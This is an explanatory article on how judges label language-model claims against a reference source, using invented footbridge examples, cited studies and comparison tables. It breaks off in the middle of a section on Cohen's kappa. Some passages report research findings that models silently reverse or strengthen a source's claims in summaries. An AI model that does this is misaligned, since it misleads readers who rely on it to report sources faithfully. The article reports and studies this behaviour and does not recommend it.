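# Scoring model claims against a reference source: attributable, extrapolatory, contradictory and unattributed

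## What it means for a source to support a claim

Attribution scoring checks a language model's output against a reference, which can be a text or a set of recorded facts. A judge, either a person or another model, compares the reference with each claim in the output, meaning each statement that can be checked on its own. The judge then labels the claim according to whether the reference supports it, conflicts with it or leaves it open. Researchers use the labels to compare models and to find out what kinds of errors they make.

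Interest in the method grew with AI search engines, which answer questions in prose with links to web pages. A link suggests that the page supports the sentence before it, but often it does not. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had 34 people check answers from four such engines. The links fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and only 74.5% of the links supported the sentence they accompanied.

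In an invented example, a chatbot answers a question about a footbridge with four sentences: "The Harrow Lane footbridge opened in 2016. It is 48 metres long. A local firm designed it. About 3,000 people cross it every day." The first three sentences link to a page on the town council's website, and the last has no link. The page's full text is: "The Harrow Lane footbridge opened to the public in June 2016. It is 84 metres long and carries walkers and cyclists over the river."

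### Support and truth

A judge who compares the answer with the council's page decides whether the page gives a reader enough reason to accept each claim, which is a separate question from whether the claim is true. If a local firm did design the bridge, the sentence about the designer is true, but the page still gives a reader no reason to believe it. The page fully supports the sentence about the opening, even if the council got the date wrong and the sentence is false because the bridge opened in 2017. A claim that conflicts with the page may also be true, since a clerk may have swapped two digits and the bridge may really be 48 metres long.

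Researchers often use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the source and "factuality" to mean agreement with the world. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) adopt this usage and note that some earlier work treated the source itself as the standard of fact, which makes the two terms equivalent. Faithfulness is narrower but more practical to check. Liu and colleagues point out that truth is hard to decide for all but the simplest claims. Checking support only requires comparing the claim with its source. A perfect result means little if the source is bad, but the reader can judge whether to trust the source.

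Some tasks require only that the output be faithful to its source. A summary of a mistaken article should report the mistake, and a record of a patient's complaints should keep symptoms that make no medical sense. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested whether models do this. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which agreed with what models treat as true in one version and conflicted with it in the other. They then asked models for summaries and measured how much less often the summaries of the conflicting versions were faithful. Under a plain request, the gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and summarised only 66.7% of the conflicting documents faithfully. Some models refused or hedged, which a reader can see, but one version of the open model Tulu-3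 silently reversed the claim in 46.9% of the documents on safety-related topics such as health misinformation.

The effect depends a lot on the material. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) compares sentences that models wrote from true, fictional and counterfactual data records. On a faithfulness scale of 1 to 5, counterfactual records lowered the score by 0.049 points, or by 0.177 according to a second judge model. A model is probably less likely to intervene when the source is a dry record than when it is a confident article about a false cure, and Zahraei and colleagues themselves found almost no gap on contested questions where models have no firm view. Both results matter for scoring because the judge is now usually a language model too, and it has to leave its own knowledge out of the comparison.

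### The "according to" test

A widely adopted definition of support comes from the Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) framework in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023). Its central test is to put "according to the source" in front of a statement and ask whether the result is accurate. For example, "According to the council's page, the footbridge opened in 2016" passes, while "According to the council's page, a local firm designed the footbridge" fails.

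The formal version has four conditions. A sentence *s* in a context *c* is attributable to a source *P* if and only if:

1. the system supplies *P* along with *s*;
2. the meaning of *s* in *c* is clear;
3. that meaning amounts to a complete declarative statement, interpretable without the rest of the conversation;
4. a "generic hearer" will, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to *P*, *s*", where *s* now stands for the complete statement.

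The middle conditions are needed because few sentences in a conversation can be understood alone. In Rashkin and colleagues' running example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". No source can support those words by themselves, so a judge has to test their meaning in context, which linguists call the explicature. Here, the explicature is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A paragraph that gives his birth date as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports this, even though it doesn't contain the number 25. A judge would not compare a reply such as "the band was The Beatles" with the source, because the conversation doesn't make clear which band the reply refers to.

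Human raters follow the same order. They first read the output without the source and decide whether they understand all of it, and then they see the source. Rashkin and colleagues found this delay crucial because raters who can see the source tend to fill gaps from it and forgive vague wording. Raters finally answer yes or no to whether the source supports the output, and a single unsupported detail makes the answer no. To check the method, Rashkin and colleagues had raters judge two small question-answering models, only one of which received the relevant passage as input. Of the interpretable answers, 87.9% passed for the model with the passage, compared with 25.2% for the model without it.

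Relying on a generic hearer is the weak point, because whether a source supports a claim can depend on what the hearer already knows. A source that lists the running times of three films supports a total for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only for someone who knows that those films make up the trilogy. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) object in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* that real raters differ in this kind of knowledge. Their example is an article about a golfer who wore "a green jacket", which supports a claim about winning the Masters Tournament if the rater follows golf. They created a separate class for claims that the document implies only when combined with outside knowledge. Among the 2,044 summary sentences they labelled, about 9% per model fell into this class, while roughly 6% of GPT-5's sentences were plainly unfaithful. A rule about background knowledge can therefore change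 a model's score by more than its outright errors do.

### Entailment and fact-checking

AIS has two outcomes, and a failed test does not distinguish a source that is silent from one that disagrees. Natural language inference, an older field, does. Its task is to take two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decide how the first bears on the second. In logical notation, with *D* for the premise and *s* for the hypothesis, the possible answers are:

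- entailment: *D* ⊨ *s* (if *D* is true, *s* is true);
- contradiction: *D* ⊨ ¬*s* (if *D* is true, *s* is false);
- neutral: neither of these holds.

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presents 570,152 such pairs built from photo captions. Given the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", a worker might write "There are animals outdoors" for entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" for neutral and "The pets are sitting on a couch" for contradiction. Raters agreed most on contradiction and least on neutral (Fleiss's kappa of 0.77 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

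Contradiction also depends on an unstated assumption that both statements describe the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. Bowman and colleagues reduced this problem by tying both sentences in each pair to the same photographed scene. In the footbridge example, the source and the claim both name the Harrow Lane bridge, so the figures of 48 metres and 84 metres contradict each other.

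Fact-checking research uses nearly the same labels as natural language inference. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators check 185,445 claims against Wikipedia and label each one "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The annotators had to find the evidence as well as judge it, so "not enough information" meant that nothing in Wikipedia could settle the claim. In natural language inference, annotators receive the premise, so "neutral" means only that this premise neither entails nor contradicts the claim.

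The two projects also treated background knowledge differently. Bowman and colleagues told workers to use the caption together with what they knew about the world. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to be cautious. Given the claim "Shakira is Canadian" and a sentence that calls her a Colombian singer, annotators were to answer "not enough information", since a person can hold two citizenships, though many readers would have answered "refuted". Recent work varies in strictness as well. Under the instructions for judge models in *FaithLens* (2025), a statement must be one that the document "strongly implies", which is a looser standard than logical entailment. Two scores can therefore differ because their makers used different standards of support, even when the label names match.

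### Two kinds of hallucination

Research on automatic summaries draws a similar distinction among hallucinations, meaning content that the source does not support. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material in the source and extrinsic if it adds material that is not there. This intrinsic class includes more than contradictions. For example, one model, summarising an article that named Sadiq Khan as a candidate for mayor of London, called him a "former London mayor", which the article did not confirm. Ji and colleagues later gave the definitions that most people now use, in which intrinsic output contradicts the source and extrinsic output cannot be verified from it. If the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary dates it to 2021, the error is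 intrinsic.

Extrinsic material can be true, and people often add it. Maynez and colleagues found hallucinations in 76.9% of the one-sentence summaries that BBC journalists had written for their own articles, mostly because the journalists added correct facts that the article body left out. By contrast, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations from the 2020 models were wrong. Those models were far weaker than today's, however, and the ones with the most prior training already had the highest share of true additions. A label that means "the source does not cover this" is therefore a poor proxy for "false", and probably a worse one as models learn more.

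### From yes or no to four labels

For a time, attribution research did not use these finer distinctions. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of automatic consistency measures, merges two of the three fact-checking labels, refuted and undecided, into a single "inconsistent" class. Liu and colleagues used the AIS test to decide whether all the links behind a sentence together supported it, then graded each link as full, partial or no support. The grades measure how much of a sentence a page supports, but they do not distinguish between claims the page contradicts and claims it doesn't mention. The claims about the footbridge's length and its designer would both receive "no support", although the council's page contradicts one and omits the other.

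Human checking is slow and expensive. In their audit, Liu and colleagues paid $1.00 for each response with links, which took about four minutes to rate, and $0.38 for each response without. With 1,450 questions and four engines, rating every answer once costs up to $5,800, and a developer would have to pay again for every new version of a model. Rashkin and colleagues used five raters per item, and even experienced raters needed more than four minutes for a news summary, so each summary took about 22 minutes of labour. Developers can't leave the checking to readers either, because across the four engines, the answers that people found most useful tended to have the least accurate links.

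In *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued for automatic scoring mainly because manual scoring is expensive. They cite about $1 per combination of question, answer and reference, which is somewhat too high because Liu and colleagues' $1 figure covered a whole response and all its links. Their system, AttrScore, has a language model assign one of three labels: attributable, extrapolatory or contradictory. An answer that puts German unemployment in 2020 at 4.31% and links to a page that gives 3.81% is contradictory. An answer about petrol prices in California that cites a page with only the national average is extrapolatory. Yue and colleagues wanted the label to identify the type of error, so that users know what to watch for and developers know what to fix.

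The labels are so similar to the older ones that Yue et al. could train judges on relabelled data from earlier work, including Bowman et al., Thorne et al. and Maynez et al.

| The source... | Language inference | Fact-checking | Hallucination research | AttrScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| supports the claim | entailment | supported | faithful | attributable |
| leaves it open | neutral | not enough information | extrinsic | extrapolatory |
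| conflicts with it | contradiction | refuted | intrinsic | contradictory |

Dammu, Naidu and colleagues (2024), in *ClaimVer*, kept the three labels but applied them to individual claims. Their system splits a text into claims and checks each against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as linked pairs of entities. Splitting sometimes drops a few words, so they added a fourth case, "no attribution", for text left without a label. They also gave each case a numerical weight to combine a text's labels into one score.

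Later work has not settled on one scheme. The judge instructions in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) keep three labels, "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory". *SEVA* (2026) returns to a yes-or-no label and records the type of error in a separate field. For example, if a claim gives the number of countries as 12 and the source gives it as 8, *SEVA* labels the claim "not attributable" and records the error as "numerical exaggeration".

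The four-label version extends Dammu and colleagues' extra case to claims that arrive without any reference. Applied to the footbridge, it gives one example of each:

- Attributable: the reference fully supports the claim (the bridge opened in 2016).
- Extrapolatory: the reference has too little information to support or refute the claim (a local firm designed it).
- Contradictory: the claim conflicts with the reference (it is 48 metres long).
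- Unattributed: the claim has no reference, or the scoring procedure gave that piece of text no label (about 3,000 people cross it every day).

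## Deciding which of the four labels a claim gets

Yue and colleagues define the judge's task as a function that takes a query *q*, an answer *a* and a reference *x*, and returns one label:

*f*(*q*, *a*, *x*) ∈ {attributable, extrapolatory, contradictory}

The label completes the sentence "according to *x*, the answer *a* to the query *q* is...". The query is included because a short answer such as "4.31%" makes no claim unless it is read with its question, in this case one about German unemployment in 2020. The function doesn't test relevance, so an accurate sentence about a bridge's length can count as attributable even if the user asked who designed the bridge.

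The function handles one reference at a time. If a sentence has two links, Yue and colleagues judge each link separately, so two pages that support a claim only in combination would both get "extrapolatory". Dammu and colleagues avoid this by checking each claim against a set of facts from a knowledge graph. In one of their examples, the claim that *Grey's Anatomy* airs on ABC in the United States is attributable because one fact in the set is that ABC broadcasts the show and another is that ABC is in the United States.

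A misprint in the AttrScore annotation guidelines swaps the definitions of "extrapolatory" and "contradictory", but the examples below the definitions have the right labels.

### An order for the questions

Yue and colleagues treat the labels as mutually exclusive. They concede that complex cases can blur the boundaries but call such cases very rare. The problem comes up as soon as a claim has several parts. The judge instructions in *Verifying the Verifiers* call for "not attributable" if any information is missing from the document and "contradictory" if any information conflicts with it. A statement with one missing detail and one wrong detail fits both rules, and the instructions don't rank them. A judge can avoid the clash by asking four questions in a fixed order:

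1. Does the claim have a reference? If not, it is unattributed.
2. Does the reference address the claim? If not, the claim is extrapolatory.
3. Does the reference conflict with any part of the claim? If so, the claim is contradictory.
4. Does the reference support every part of the claim? If so, the claim is attributable. If not, it has partial support, which counts as extrapolatory in a scheme that has no separate label for it.

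The scorer checks whether a claim conflicts with the source before checking whether the source supports it, so that an error in one half of a sentence isn't missed because the other half is correct.

The annotation instructions in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) can be used to decide whether a reference addresses a claim. Sentences count as supporting evidence if, supposing they were true, they would give a reader more reason to believe the claim, and as refuting evidence if they would give more reason to disbelieve it. A reference that does neither doesn't address the claim, even if it covers the same topic. This test is too weak to decide whether a reference fully supports a claim, because a reference can make a claim somewhat more likely without establishing it.

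Yue and colleagues built training examples in which the same claim gets different labels depending on the reference. The claim that the apostle Paul had a thorn in his side is attributable when the reference is the Wikipedia article on the phrase "thorn in the flesh". It is contradictory when the reference is a doctored copy of that article that names John instead, and extrapolatory when the reference is the article on the letter thorn.

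A fuller example uses a second invented bridge, the Quay Street footbridge. A user asks a chatbot about the bridge, and the chatbot's only source is a page that reads: "The Quay Street footbridge opened in May 2019. It is 120 metres long and is made of steel." The chatbot answers: "The Quay Street footbridge opened in 2019. It is 150 metres long. A local firm designed it. It is made of steel and needs little upkeep. It is the city's most popular bridge." Every sentence in the answer except the last links to the page.

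| Claim | Comparison with the page | Label |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 2019 | The page gives May 2019 | attributable |
| It is 150 metres long | The page gives 120 metres | contradictory |
| A local firm designed it | The page names no designer | extrapolatory |
| It is made of steel and needs little upkeep | The page supports "steel" and has nothing on upkeep | mixed (partial support) |
| It is the city's most popular bridge | The sentence has no link | unattributed |

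The claim that the bridge opened in 2019 is supported because the page gives the opening date as May 2019. If the page gave only the year, it would not support a claim that the bridge opened in May.

Schemes differ most on mixed claims. AttrScore requires full support, so a mixed claim is extrapolatory. In *VeriFact* (2025), clinicians checked claims against patients' records and used "not supported" for both partial support and contradiction, and "not addressed" for claims the record doesn't mention. The instructions in *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026) go further and count a compound claim as refuted if any essential part lacks support.

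Judges can also miss that a claim is mixed. In sample output from Dammu and colleagues, their system labels the claim that Crater Lake is the main feature of Crater Lake National Park as attributable, based only on the fact that the lake lies inside the park. In another sample, the system accepts that Robert Swenson played the villain Bane in *Batman & Robin*, based on a record that lists Swenson in the cast but doesn't mention Bane. Both claims may well be true, but the system seems to have supplied the missing part of each itself.

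### When two numbers conflict

A judge needs a rule for how close two numbers must be to match. The contradictory answer on German unemployment was off by half a percentage point (4.31% against 3.81%), but Yue and colleagues apply the same label to a much smaller gap. An answer put the average salary of an Amazon software engineer at $131,930, while the linked page showed $132,147, a difference of about 0.16%. GPT-4, one of the judges they tested in 2023, accepted the answer because the figures were "very close". Yue and colleagues count this as an error because GPT-4 failed to distinguish "equal to" from "approximately equal to".

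Later work spells out the options. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), a protocol for checking numbers in model output, defines several kinds of match between a displayed value *v̂* and the source's value *v\**:

- exact: *v̂* = *v\**;
- rounded to *d* decimal places: round<sub>*d*</sub>(*v̂*) = round<sub>*d*</sub>(*v\**);
- approximate: a set tolerance, tied to qualifiers such as "about".

The choice of *d* can change the label. The two German figures match at *d* = 0, where both round to 4, but conflict at *d* = 1, where they become 4.3 and 3.8. *NumTrace* (2026), an audit of AI agents that write financial analysis, takes the precision from the claim, so the digits must agree at whatever rounding the claim states. Under this rule, "4%" would match the page on German unemployment and "$132,000" would match the page on salaries, but "$131,930" would not.

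Other projects use cruder rules. *DailyReport* (2026) requires an exact match when two figures have the same number of digits and accepts rounding when they don't, so 100 and 110 conflict but 100.1 and 100 agree. The instructions for tabular data let the judge accept any approximate match, such as 4.8 for "5", so a judge could easily accept the salary too. Taking the precision from the claim seems the best of these rules, because a reader who sees "$131,930" will expect to find that figure on the page.

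Two figures can also differ without conflicting if they measure different things. *NumTrace* therefore separates a number's value from its binding, meaning the entity, period, unit and so on that the number belongs to. If an answer gave 3.81% as the German rate for 2021, the value would match the page but the year would not. The claim would be extrapolatory if the page covered only 2020, and contradictory if the page gave a different rate for 2021.

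Binding errors were common in one study of research papers written by AI agents. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 such papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agents' files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only looked for the value in the files accepted 87–95% of these misplaced numbers.

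Binding also casts doubt on two of AttrScore's own labels. The salary question was about 2022, while the page averaged reports from the 12 months before April 2023. A strict judge could decide that the page doesn't cover the right period and choose "extrapolatory". That also looks like a better label than Yue and colleagues' "contradictory" for an answer that gives Norway's coastline as 100,915 km, including fjords and islands. The linked page gives 2,650 km for a straight line along the sea borders and "over 25,000 kilometers" for a low-resolution measurement. Coastlines get longer as the measurement includes smaller inlets, and "over 25,000" doesn't rule out 100,915.

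### Silence and refutation

A claim is contradictory only if the source entails that it is false, written *D* ⊨ ¬*s* in the notation of natural language inference. The weaker condition that the source does not entail the claim (*D* ⊭ *s*) is not enough. For example, the page about the Quay Street bridge names no designer, so it does not contradict the claim that a local firm designed it.

Judges need firm instructions for distinguishing claims the source contradicts from claims it doesn't address. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedic claims from a language model, reserves "refuted" for cases where the evidence states something logically incompatible with the claim, such as a founding date of 1920 when the claim gives 1850. If the evidence doesn't mention the subject, the verdict must be "insufficient". According to *LLMpedia*, a naive judge without this rule inflates the rate of false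 claims and blurs the difference between gaps in knowledge and errors. *VeriTrail* (2025) similarly required human annotators to provide the refuting evidence whenever they decided that a source refuted part of a claim.

Failing to find support for a claim is weak evidence that it is false, even when the search is careful. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a conservative checker that traces numbers in a paper to the experiment that produced them. Human annotators judged 72% of the claims it could not certify to be traceable in one sample and 57% in another. Treating every uncertified number as false would have rejected more sound claims than unsound ones.

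Two ketchup cases in AttrScore show that a source can be on the same topic as a claim without supporting or contradicting it. One answer stated that ketchup was sold in the 1830s as a remedy for indigestion and other complaints. The passage it cited covered Henry Heinz's recipe of the 1870s and the company's sales by 1905, so the claim is extrapolatory. The second case is harder to label. The answer dated the belief in ketchup's medical uses to the early 1800s, and its reference describes a Dr Bennett who recommended tomatoes for the same complaints and published recipes for tomato ketchup in pill form. GPT-4 labelled the answer attributable, but Yue and colleagues labelled it extrapolatory and listed the case as a failure to compare fine details. They don't name the missing detail, but it is probably the date, since the passage they print doesn't give one.

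#### Complete sources

An omission does count against a claim if the source is complete. Yue and colleagues label as contradictory an answer that names Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher, as an author of a paper. The reference lists six authors, none of them Ng. The page never states that Ng is not an author, so the rule in *LLMpedia*, read literally, would give "insufficient". "Contradictory" is the more sensible label because a paper's author list is supposed to name every author.

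Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, turn this reasoning into a condition. Let *S*(*q*) be the scope of the question and *S*(*E*) the scope that the evidence covers. If the evidence doesn't mention something, a judge may answer "no" only if

1. the evidence is complete for *S*(*E*), and
2. *S*(*q*) ⊆ *S*(*E*), meaning that its scope includes everything the question asks about.

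Suppose a user asks whether any paper at a conference has a certain phrase in its title. If the phrase doesn't appear in the official index of all titles, the answer is no. If the only source is the top 20 search results, or a complete index of the main track, and the phrase doesn't appear there, the answer is unknown.

Min and colleagues tested three fairly small models on pairs of cases with the same question and listed facts that differed only in whether the list was complete. With a plain prompt, the models wrongly answered "no" in 37.2% (Qwen3.5-9B), 40.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 76.0% (Gemma-4-12B) of the cases where the right answer was "unknown". Stating the rule in the prompt cut these rates to 26.9%, 13.3% and 44.6%. The models did worst when they had to infer from the type of source that a list was partial, recognising at most 27.9% of such lists in the main test conditions. Larger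 models may do better, but a judge's instructions should probably state whether a source is complete.

#### Claims with "never" and "all"

A claim that something never happened is easy to refute and hard to support. Dammu and colleagues give the example "Southwest Airlines has never operated any Boeing 737 models". Their knowledge graph lists Southwest as an operator of the Boeing 737 MAX, and this single instance makes the claim contradictory. To support the claim, the graph would have needed a complete record of Southwest's fleet.

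The instance has to meet every condition in the claim. The same system labels as contradictory the statement that Pope Benedict XVI never appointed anyone significant within the Catholic Church, because the graph records that he appointed Rutilio del Riego Jáñez. The cited facts connect the appointee to the Church but do not show that he was significant, so the label depends on a judgement that the system added.

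One exception also refutes a claim that uses "all". *Peerify* (2026), which checks reviewers' statements against the papers under review, nevertheless gives "partially supported" to the statement that a method outperforms all baselines when the paper shows that it outperforms most of them. Under the order of questions above, the statement would be contradictory. From the milder label, a reader can learn that the reviewer was nearly right, but not that the paper contains a counterexample.

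A source can also support a negative claim directly. In another AttrScore case, a user asked when the video game *GTA 6* would come out, and the answer was that its maker had not officially announced a date. The reference gave an estimated release of late 2024 and added that there was "no official confirmation". GPT-4 labeled the answer extrapolatory because the page didn't confirm an announcement. Yue and colleagues label it attributable because the answer claims that there was no announcement, and the page states this. If the page had given only the estimate, the answer would have been extrapolatory.

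### Changes in the strength of a claim

An answer can keep a source's subject, names and figures and still assert more than the source does. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM questions about up to 300 documents on the legal fight over TikTok in the United States. They found at least one hallucination in 12 of 40 responses. Few of the hallucinations involved invented names or numbers. A common error, which they call attribution drift, was to restate someone's opinion as fact. For example, a senator's view from a hearing became a plain statement about TikTok's dangers. The sample is small and one person did all the labelling, so the study is better evidence for the kinds of error than for how often they occur.

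A judge can catch attribution drift by applying the "according to" test to a claim's exact wording. A hearing transcript supports "the senator considers TikTok dangerous" but not "TikTok is dangerous". The stronger claim is extrapolatory because the transcript neither establishes nor contradicts it. Similarly, if the Quay Street page quoted the builder as expecting little upkeep, "the builder expects it to need little upkeep" would be attributable, but "it needs little upkeep" would be extrapolatory.

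Dropping a hedge has the same effect. A report that a drug may cause a rash doesn't support the claim that it causes one. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when models rewrite single sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. They used another model to judge which version of each sentence expressed more certainty. Averaged over four rewriting tasks, the share of rewrites that changed the level of certainty ranged from 30.0% for GPT-5.4-nano to 49.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it.

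Models can also make a claim weaker. Zahraei and colleagues, whose test of summaries used articles that conflict with what models believe, describe several ways in which a summary can weaken or overturn a source's claim, and they do not all call for the same label:

- The summary changes "confirmed" to "claims" or "alleges". Strictly, the source still supports the weaker wording, since a study that confirms something also claims it. A judge who checks only entailment would choose "attributable", although the new wording suggests a doubt that the source doesn't express.
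- The summary adds a word such as "debunked". This conflicts with a source that presents the finding as established, so the claim is contradictory.
- The summary reverses the finding without telling the reader. This is also contradictory.

The four labels can't record the first of these changes, because everything in the sentence is supported. An evaluator who cares about tone and confidence needs a separate check. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions on certainty in its checklist for judging summaries. They cover, for example, whether the summary leaves out words such as "may" or "suggests", and whether it presents a preliminary finding as established fact.

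Such a check will be noisier than a check on dates or lengths. When Belem and colleagues had 129 people compare the certainty of paired texts, agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). People can easily tell "may cause" from "causes", but they probably differ on whether "suggests" is weaker than "indicates". A labelling guide should therefore specify in advance how common pairs compare.

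### Two meanings of "unattributed"

Dammu and colleagues use "no attribution" for the few words that their system loses when it splits a text. These are typically stop-words, such as "and" or "the", which contain no claim by themselves. The label therefore describes the scoring procedure and is not a criticism of the text.

In work on answers with citations, "unattributed" describes the answer. The claim "It is the city's most popular bridge" is unattributed because the chatbot gave no source for it. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* applies this idea to numbers. A "bare number", which the model has not tied to a recorded claim, always stays unverified.

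The difference matters when the splitting step drops more than a stop-word. Suppose a system extracts "it is made of steel" from the Quay Street answer but drops "and needs little upkeep". The dropped words are unattributed in Dammu and colleagues' sense, even though the sentence has a link. Putting them in the same category as the claim about popularity would count the scoring system's mistake against the chatbot. The two counts should stay separate, and dropped words that contain a claim should go back to the judge.

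A missing citation also doesn't mean that support is missing. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied "deep research" systems, in which several AI agents search the web and write a report together. They had access to everything that each agent had read, so they could test support first and look at citations afterwards. Their method sorts faulty sentences into four types:

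- hallucination: the agent's input does not fully support the sentence;
- uncited input reliance: the input supports the sentence, but only with the help of material that had no citation;
- uncited output: cited input supports the sentence, but the agent gave it no citation;
- insufficient citations: the sentence has citations, but they leave out some of the sources it needs.

In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the agent that assembles the report. Only about 31% of that agent's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. The method behind these figures matched human labels on only 76% of 50 sentences, but the result suggests that many unattributed claims in such reports have a source that the system failed to pass on. A judge who sees only the finished answer can't tell these claims from inventions, so "unattributed" is the right label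 for both.

"Unattributed" and "extrapolatory" should be separate labels, even though neither kind of claim has support. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, show what can go wrong when a judge learns from data that mixes them up. They trained a small model to label scientific claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. In one version of the training data, every example of the last kind had a placeholder instead of evidence. The model got a perfect score on new placeholders, but it failed to recognise any of 54 examples in which the evidence was related to the claim but insufficient, and it was confident in its wrong answers. It had learned to detect the placeholder, which a simple program can do. A program should therefore check whether a claim has a reference before the judge sees it, although some uncited sentences, such as greetings,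 need no source.

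## How many labels to use

The page about the Quay Street footbridge supports "made of steel" but not "needs little upkeep" in one sentence of the chatbot's answer, and it contradicts the length given in another. Few labelling schemes can record both partial support and contradiction. In some schemes the judge records how much of a claim the source supports, while in others the judge records what is wrong with the claim.

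### Degree of support and kind of error

Liu and colleagues graded links as giving full, partial or no support. They had no separate grade for contradictions, which can receive either of the two lower grades. AttrScore labels contradictions separately, but Yue and colleagues put partial support and no support under the same label, "extrapolatory".

Degrees of support are useful when a sentence has several links. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that credits cycling with better cardiovascular health and lower cholesterol, with one link for each benefit. Each page supports half of the sentence, and together they support all of it. A "partial support" label distinguishes these links from irrelevant ones, whereas AttrScore would give both the same label.

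The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation backed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a similar three-grade scale in its track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The track covers systems that search for passages and then write an answer that cites them. The grades, described in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), do not include contradiction. "No support" means that the passage is "completely irrelevant" and supports no part of the sentence. If the passage gives a bridge's length as 120 metres and the answer gives 150, the judge has to choose "no support" even though the passage is highly relevant.

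*Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines the two kinds of scale. Its benchmark for testing judges, CAQA, has four labels: supportive, partially supportive, contradictory and irrelevant. The paper treats "irrelevant" as equivalent to AttrScore's "extrapolatory", although AttrScore's label also covers partial support.

The table applies five schemes to the Quay Street answer. The labels for ClaimVer, the system by Dammu and colleagues, are based on a hypothetical knowledge graph with the same facts as the page.

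| Claim | Two labels | AttrScore | ClaimVer | CAQA | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 2019 (the page agrees) | supported | attributable | attributable | supportive | full support |
| It is made of steel and needs little upkeep (the page supports half) | not supported | extrapolatory | one attributable claim, one extrapolatory | partially supportive | partial support |
| A local firm designed it (the page is silent) | not supported | extrapolatory | extrapolatory | irrelevant | no support |
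| It is 150 metres long (the page gives 120) | not supported | contradictory | contradictory | contradictory | no support |
| It is the city's most popular bridge (no link) | not supported | no label | extrapolatory | no label | no support |
| **What the scheme loses** | kind of error, degree of support | degree of support | whether the answer gave a link | whether an unhelpful page is on topic | contradictions, missing links |

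TREC's three cases of "no support" would each need a different fix, because the chatbot misreported a number in one, added a detail in another and left out a link in the third.

ClaimVer recovers some of the lost detail by splitting extrapolatory claims by whether the graph contains any relevant facts. The split matters because the label is so common, covering 1,068 of 1,677 claims (64%) in Dammu and colleagues' test data.

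An evaluator can merge labels after judging but can't split them without judging the claims again. Yue and colleagues ran into this problem when they converted older datasets into training data for AttrScore. FactCC, a dataset of summaries, had only the labels "correct" and "incorrect", so they labeled every incorrect summary extrapolatory, including any that contradicted its article. In XENT, another summary dataset, they labeled "non-factual" hallucinations contradictory, although a detail can be false without conflicting with the article. A judge trained on these examples probably learns an unclear distinction between claims the source doesn't address and claims it contradicts.

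### The TREC 2024 judgements

Thakur and colleagues compared human judges with OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers from 45 submissions to 36 topics. The topics came from recent Bing searches that called for long answers. Each judgement covered one sentence and the first passage it cited, typically 500 to 1,000 characters long. For 22 topics, NIST's judges made 6,742 judgements without seeing GPT-4o's label. For the other 14, they saw the label and could change it, and they made another 4,165 judgements.

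Judging only the first citation kept the cost down, but it weakens the case for partial grades. The sentence about cycling would get "partial support" even though its two citations together fully support it.

Working from scratch, humans and GPT-4o chose the same label for 56% of pairs. Humans gave 2,752 full, 1,652 partial and 2,338 no support, while GPT-4o gave 3,110, 2,421 and 1,211. The reported percentages and these totals together determine how the labels matched up:

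| Human label | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Partial | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% |
| None | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% |

In about five out of six disagreements, one of the two judges chose "partial support". The most common disagreement, at 15.1% of all pairs, was over passages that GPT-4o considered partial support and the human considered no support. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes chose "partial support" because a passage had the same theme as the sentence, even though the passage supported nothing in the sentence.

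#### Merging the grades

The same figures show what would have happened with two labels. If partial support counts as no support, the judges agree on 73.9% of pairs. If it counts as support, they agree on 74.7%. Some of this improvement is luck, since judges with fewer labels to choose from match more often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

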